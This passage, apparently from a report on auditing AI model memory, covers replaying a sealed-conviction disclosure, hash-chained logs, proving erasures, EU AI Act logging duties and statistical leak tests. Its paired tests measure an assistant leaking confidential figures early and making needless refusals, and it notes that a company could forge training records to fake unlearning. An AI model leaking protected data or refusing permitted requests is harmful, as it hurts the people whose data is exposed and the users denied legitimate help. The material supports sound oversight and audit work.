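The rule can also change while a monitor, a program that checks events as they arrive, is running. Monitors usually keep a compact summary of the past instead of the whole log. In *Policy Change for Treelike Monitors*, Hublet, Nevatia and Schneider (2026) ask when a monitor can switch to a new policy using only that summary.

Their example is a public registry that must notify people of certain actions within 30 days, until the law shortens the limit to 15. The monitor can always switch to the new limit, because it already tracks how long each notice has been outstanding.

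Lengthening a limit can be harder. Once a notice is overdue, a monitor for the 15-day rule may store only that fact. If the limit then becomes 30 days, the monitor can't distinguish a notice that is 20 days old, and now on time, from one that is 40 days old.

In the extreme case, the old policy allowed everything, so the monitor didn't need to record anything. Item B is close to this, because a monitor that starts on 1 June can't list the recruiters who had already heard about the conviction and now need to disregard it.

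The paper counts a monitor's switch to a new policy as successful only if, from then on, the monitor gives the same verdicts as if it had checked the new policy from the beginning. For the logic the paper covers, a program can decide whether a given switch is always possible, though the hardest cases take an enormous amount of computation.

The law doesn't always require that. If a notice had been outstanding for 20 days when the limit fell to 15, the new monitor would immediately report a violation, even though the registry had ten days left under the old rule. Lawmakers need to say what happens to deadlines already running. The auditor needs every past version of the rule, with its dates, to judge each act by the version that applied to it.

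Keeping the full log avoids the problem of lost history, because the auditor can check it against any policy later. But the log may contain information that the company has a duty to erase.

### A replay of 2 June

A replay doesn't need the full log. Suppose the court seals item B at 09:00 on 1 June and its notice reaches the legal department at 16:00 that day. Nobody updates the assistant's table of duties until 09:00 on 4 June. At 11:20 on 2 June, a recruiter asks about the applicant, and the assistant discloses the conviction. The auditor can apply the same rule, that nobody may disclose a sealed conviction to recruiters, with three different sets of information:

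| Information used | Status at 11:20 on 2 June | Was the disclosure allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's table as it then stood | Public | Yes |
| Everything the company had received | Sealed | No |
| The court's own record | Sealed | No |

The court's record shows a breach, and the assistant's table shows that the software did what the company had told it to. The company's post shows that the problem was in the legal department, which had the order for more than 19 hours before the disclosure and didn't pass it on.

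If the assistant's table had instead already listed the record as sealed, the rule was right but the assistant failed to enforce it. If the table mistakenly listed the record as sealed while it was still public, the disclosure broke no court order, but the auditor should still report it because the assistant did not follow its own rule.

Besides the case identifier, status and dates, the replay needs the recipient's name and the identifiers of the records that reached the prompt. The auditor doesn't need to ask the model the same question again. CIMemories found that a model's answer may differ between runs, so a harmless answer in July wouldn't show what the model's output was in June.

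The replay depends on accurate times. Someone who wanted to hide the delay could change 4 June to 2 June in the table. The system should therefore record the times itself. It can also make changes visible by including in each log entry a hash of the previous entry. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. If the auditor receives the latest hash every evening, nobody can alter an older entry without breaking the chain of hashes that leads to the one the auditor holds.

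### Proving an erasure without keeping what was erased

A tamper-evident log is a problem when an entry contains information the company must erase. Suppose one entry is "11 May: deleted 'takes epilepsy medication' from the profile of employee 4471". This is good proof of the deletion, but it also preserves the remark. Removing the entry would break the chain of hashes and make an honest company look as if it had tampered with the log. The company can avoid this by never copying the text of records into the log.

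It still needs some proof, because the GDPR requires an organisation to be able to demonstrate that it complies. It could use four methods:

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the deleted text | Whether a text found later is exactly the same | Someone can guess the text and check the guess |
| Redacted log | That a deletion of certain records ran at a certain time | The remaining details may still reveal the fact |
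| Short-lived log | Everything, until it expires | It may expire before anyone complains |
| Sealed copy for the auditor | Everything | The company still holds the fact |

Hashes are less safe than they look because anyone can hash likely texts and look for a match, even though nobody can calculate the text directly from its hash. If the company has 5,000 employees and a list of medicines and illnesses has 10,000 entries, there are 50 million possible pairs of employee and entry. An ordinary graphics card can calculate more than a billion simple hashes a second, so it could try every pair in under a second.

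Including a long secret key in the calculation prevents this for anyone without the key, and destroying the key later makes the hash useless to everyone. But even a keyed hash is poor evidence that nothing remains. "Takes epilepsy medication" and "on tablets for epilepsy" have unrelated hashes, so the auditor could find an exact copy in a restored backup but not a summary.

A redacted log is usually a better choice. It might record that on 11 May the system deleted record 8841 and the two records derived from it, following request 312. Lin and colleagues point out that a record of which entries came from which need not contain the deleted text, and that any audit data the company keeps is still subject to its erasure rules. The redaction has to cover labels too, because a label like "Health information, night-shift restriction" would reveal most of the secret to a colleague.

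Short-lived logs suit the details an engineer needs to confirm that a deletion worked. The company could keep the full list of affected records until it has answered the employee, then reduce it to the redacted entry. Deleting everything that quickly would be risky, because the employee may complain to the regulator months later.

A sealed copy, which only the auditor can open, is reasonable for items B and C if the company has a legal reason to keep them. For item D, a sealed copy defeats the purpose unless an exception applies.

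An auditor could also verify deletion by comparing two stores. *Retention You Can Predict, Scope and Delete* (Jawahar, Maggioni and colleagues, 2026) describes a store in which deleting an item leaves exactly the same bytes as if the item had never been there. To audit such a store, the auditor could build a fresh one from the records that should remain and compare it with the existing one, without seeing the deleted text.

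Jawahar and colleagues cite research showing that some ordinary databases only marked embeddings as deleted, and that people could reconstruct them from the index files. Their own guarantee applies to a small designed store with room for 8 to 64 items, not to the memory of a working assistant, and it doesn't cover backups or logs.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Some companies will have a legal duty to keep logs. The European Union's AI Act requires systems it classes as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The companies that supply and use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Other laws can change that period, and the Act specifically mentions data protection law.

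These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but in July the European Union adopted a regulation that postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including evaluating job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices.

If the hospital company uses its assistant to rank applicants in the EU, the assistant would probably count as high-risk. The new duties for high-risk systems begin on 2 December 2027, and only one event that year involving the four items comes later, the review of item C on 21 December. The duties cover a system already in use before 2 December only if its design changes significantly from that date on. However, suppliers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if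 the design doesn't change.

The technical standards are also late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard on quality management for high-risk systems and no other standards for those systems. The draft standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), has headings for events that suggest a risk, a substantial modification of the system, or a need for monitoring after it goes on sale.

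A log could easily meet those purposes without recording which version of a confidentiality rule was in force when the assistant answered a recruiter, so the company would have to add that information itself. The six-month minimum is also short for item B, where the applicant might not learn of the disclosure until much later.

### The same question before and after a trigger

Logs record what happened to the people who used the assistant. To find out how it would treat others, the auditor can run a paired test by asking it the same question just before and just after a trigger.

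For item A, the auditor makes two copies of the assistant with the same memory. The memory includes invented company results with a randomly chosen profit, such as $12.37 million. In one copy it is 06:55 on 3 March and the company hasn't released the results. In the other it is 07:05 and it has. The auditor asks both copies what the profit was. The pair counts as correct only if the first copy withholds the figure and the second gives it.

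An assistant that always refuses and one that always answers each get half of the individual answers right, but neither gets any pairs right. The auditor should still report leaks and needless refusals separately, because a company may tolerate a few late refusals about its results but no early leaks.

The audit needs extra cases to check that the assistant responds to the right trigger. In one, the clock passes 07:00 but the board has postponed the release. An assistant that looks only at the clock would pass every ordinary pair and fail this one. The auditor also needs to put each question to a fresh copy of the assistant, because Saleh and colleagues found that asking about a deleted fact can put it back into memory.

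The other items need different versions of the test:

- For item B, the company may have decided that its assistant never supplies criminal history. Both answers should then be refusals, and the auditor checks that they don't differ in a way that reveals the sealing order.
- For item C, the auditor runs the clean-up program on an invented file that is due for erasure, once with a legal hold in place and once after the lawyers have lifted it. The file should survive the first run but not the second.
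- For item D, the auditor asks the assistant to plan a rota before and after the request to erase. The employee should be offered night shifts in the second rota like anyone else, even if neither rota mentions medication.

### How much 300 clean trials can show

Suppose the assistant answers 300 questions before the release without a leak. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of leaking, the chance of seeing no leaks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. Solving (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05 for the leak rate p gives 0.99%, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the leak rate is below about 1%. When there are no leaks, dividing 3 by the number of answers gives a quick approximation of this limit. With one leak in the 300 answers, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

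This result covers only leaks before the release. The auditor needs another 300 answers from after the release to make the same statement about needless refusals. Three hundred pairs would provide those answers.

A leak rate just below 1% is still too high for item A, because 100 employees may ask about the results in February. To keep the chance of any leak across 100 conversations below 5%, the rate has to be below about 0.05%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take roughly 5,840 trials without a leak. That many trials is practical if a program asks and grades the questions, but the program would also have to recognise hints reliably.

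The calculation fails if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the auditor wrote 10 basic questions and 30 rewordings of each. If the assistant always treats rewordings of the same question alike, the test contains only 10 independent trials. With 10 clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the leak rate is about 26%.

Most cases lie between these extremes. If m prompts come from each basic question, and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes, the n prompts provide about as much information as

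n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n = 300, m = 30 and ρ = 0.2, the result is about 44, and the limit on the leak rate rises to about 6.6%. A clean test gives no estimate of ρ, because every outcome was the same, so the auditor has to assume a value or take one from earlier tests that did produce failures.

Using many different questions therefore helps, preferably a random sample of what employees actually ask. Even then, the result doesn't apply to someone who searches patiently for a wording that works, or to the assistant after its developer replaces the model.

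### Five properties and a test of changing access

Lin and colleagues' survey offers a broader checklist for an assistant's memory. They propose five properties, and a system meets their standard only if it has all five at once:

| Property | What it requires | Example at the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Write authorization | Every entry has an authenticated source with permission to write it | An employee can't create an entry saying that the board has released the results |
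| Provenance visibility | An authorised auditor can trace each entry back to its sources, through every summary | The hiring note leads back to the court record from January |
| Principal-scoped retrieval | A search returns only entries that the person asking may currently see | A recruiter's search after the sealing doesn't return the conviction |
| Rollbackability | The system can restore an earlier memory, but with today's erasures and access rules applied | Restoring April's memory in June doesn't bring back the remark about medication |
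| Verified forgetting | Test questions expose a deleted fact no more often than a limit set in advance | Questions about the employee's health almost never reveal the medication |

An empty memory would do well on most of this list, so the survey adds a test of usefulness. The assistant must reach a minimum score on legitimate tasks that depend on memory, and that minimum must be higher than its score with memory turned off.

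Verified forgetting uses an absolute limit rather than a comparison with an assistant that never received the fact. If a colleague had separately mentioned the epilepsy, both assistants might reveal it equally often. The comparison would then suggest that no trace of the employee's remark remained, which could be true, but anyone could still learn about the epilepsy by asking.

The list is a good guide to the memory system but omits some of what a timed duty needs. If the auditor accepted the company's own table as the policy, the assistant could satisfy principal-scoped retrieval on 2 June and still disclose a sealed conviction. None of the five properties directly requires a company to keep a file that is under a legal hold, although the usefulness test might reveal that something was missing.

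The survey also proposes a test for changes in access, using a collaborator on a project whose release settings are confidential. The tester runs three versions of the same history. The collaborator keeps access to the settings in the first, loses it in the second, and loses and then regains it in the third.

The hospital accountant who moves from finance to recruitment in February could serve as a test case. If they stay in finance, the assistant should discuss the unpublished results with them. Once they move to recruitment, it should stop. If they move back two weeks later, it should start again, but it might keep refusing because it remembers its earlier refusal. A test that only removed access would not reveal this mistake.

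The tester then looks for where the three versions first differ: in what the search returned, what reached the model, or what the assistant said or did. If the search still returns the results after the accountant moves to recruitment, the access check is at fault. If the search returns nothing and the answer still contains the figure, the figure must have come from elsewhere, such as a summary left in the conversation.

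Another version deletes the settings and then restores an older snapshot. The assistant gets the same questions before the deletion, after it and after the restoration. A final task checks that the assistant still helps the collaborator when the work needs different settings that they are still allowed to see. Lin and colleagues propose the test but give no results for it.

### Can an outsider prove that a model has forgotten?

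All these tests are harder to apply to a trained model, because nobody can search its weights for a sentence. Suppose the hospital company had trained a model on staff chats, including the remark about medication, and later said that it had removed the remark's influence. One could argue that no outsider can ever confirm this:

1. An outsider can only ask the model a limited number of questions.
2. A model that still contains the remark can give the same answers to all of those questions as one that doesn't.
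3. So no set of answers proves that the remark is gone.

Access to the weights may not be enough either. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022), Thudi, Jia, Shumailov and Papernot argued that training on different data can lead to almost the same model. A company could then produce a false training record that leaves out the remark but ends with the company's existing weights. They concluded that deletion is a property of the procedure a company follows, so an auditor has to check the procedure.

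Baluta and colleagues replied in 2023 that such forgeries are harder than this suggests. They gave conditions under which no other data could have produced exactly the same training step, and an auditor can check these conditions on saved checkpoints. They also found that small differences grew during further training. Their result helps an auditor who has the checkpoints and insists on an exact match, but an outsider has neither the checkpoints nor the training data.

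The possibility of forgery also matters less to the employee than to the auditor. If honest training without the remark would have produced exactly the same weights, the model can't reveal the medication any more than one that never saw the remark, whatever the company did. The false record would still be a serious deception. This argument requires identical weights, because two models that are only similar could differ in whether they reveal the medication.

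A more practical reply is that the law requires less than absolute proof. The European Data Protection Board asks whether the likelihood of extracting personal data is insignificant, and a well-designed test can provide evidence about that. Outside tests are also effective for proving failure. If the model names the employee's medicine and no other source could explain the answer, that one answer disproves the company's claim.

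An auditor who can prepare before the model is trained can learn more by planting invented remarks with random ten-digit codes in the staff chats, then asking the company to delete half of them. If the model produces the deleted codes more often than codes that were never planted, the deletion failed. If it doesn't, the auditor has evidence that the company's deletion procedure works, provided the company couldn't tell the planted remarks from real ones and delete them more carefully.

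The argument from limited questions is sound, but it applies to any system that the auditor can only question, including a separate memory. With a database, the company can also let the auditor search for the remark and follow the links to its copies to see whether they are gone. For a trained model, the most convincing evidence is a record of retraining without the remark, which the auditor can check by repeating part of the retraining.
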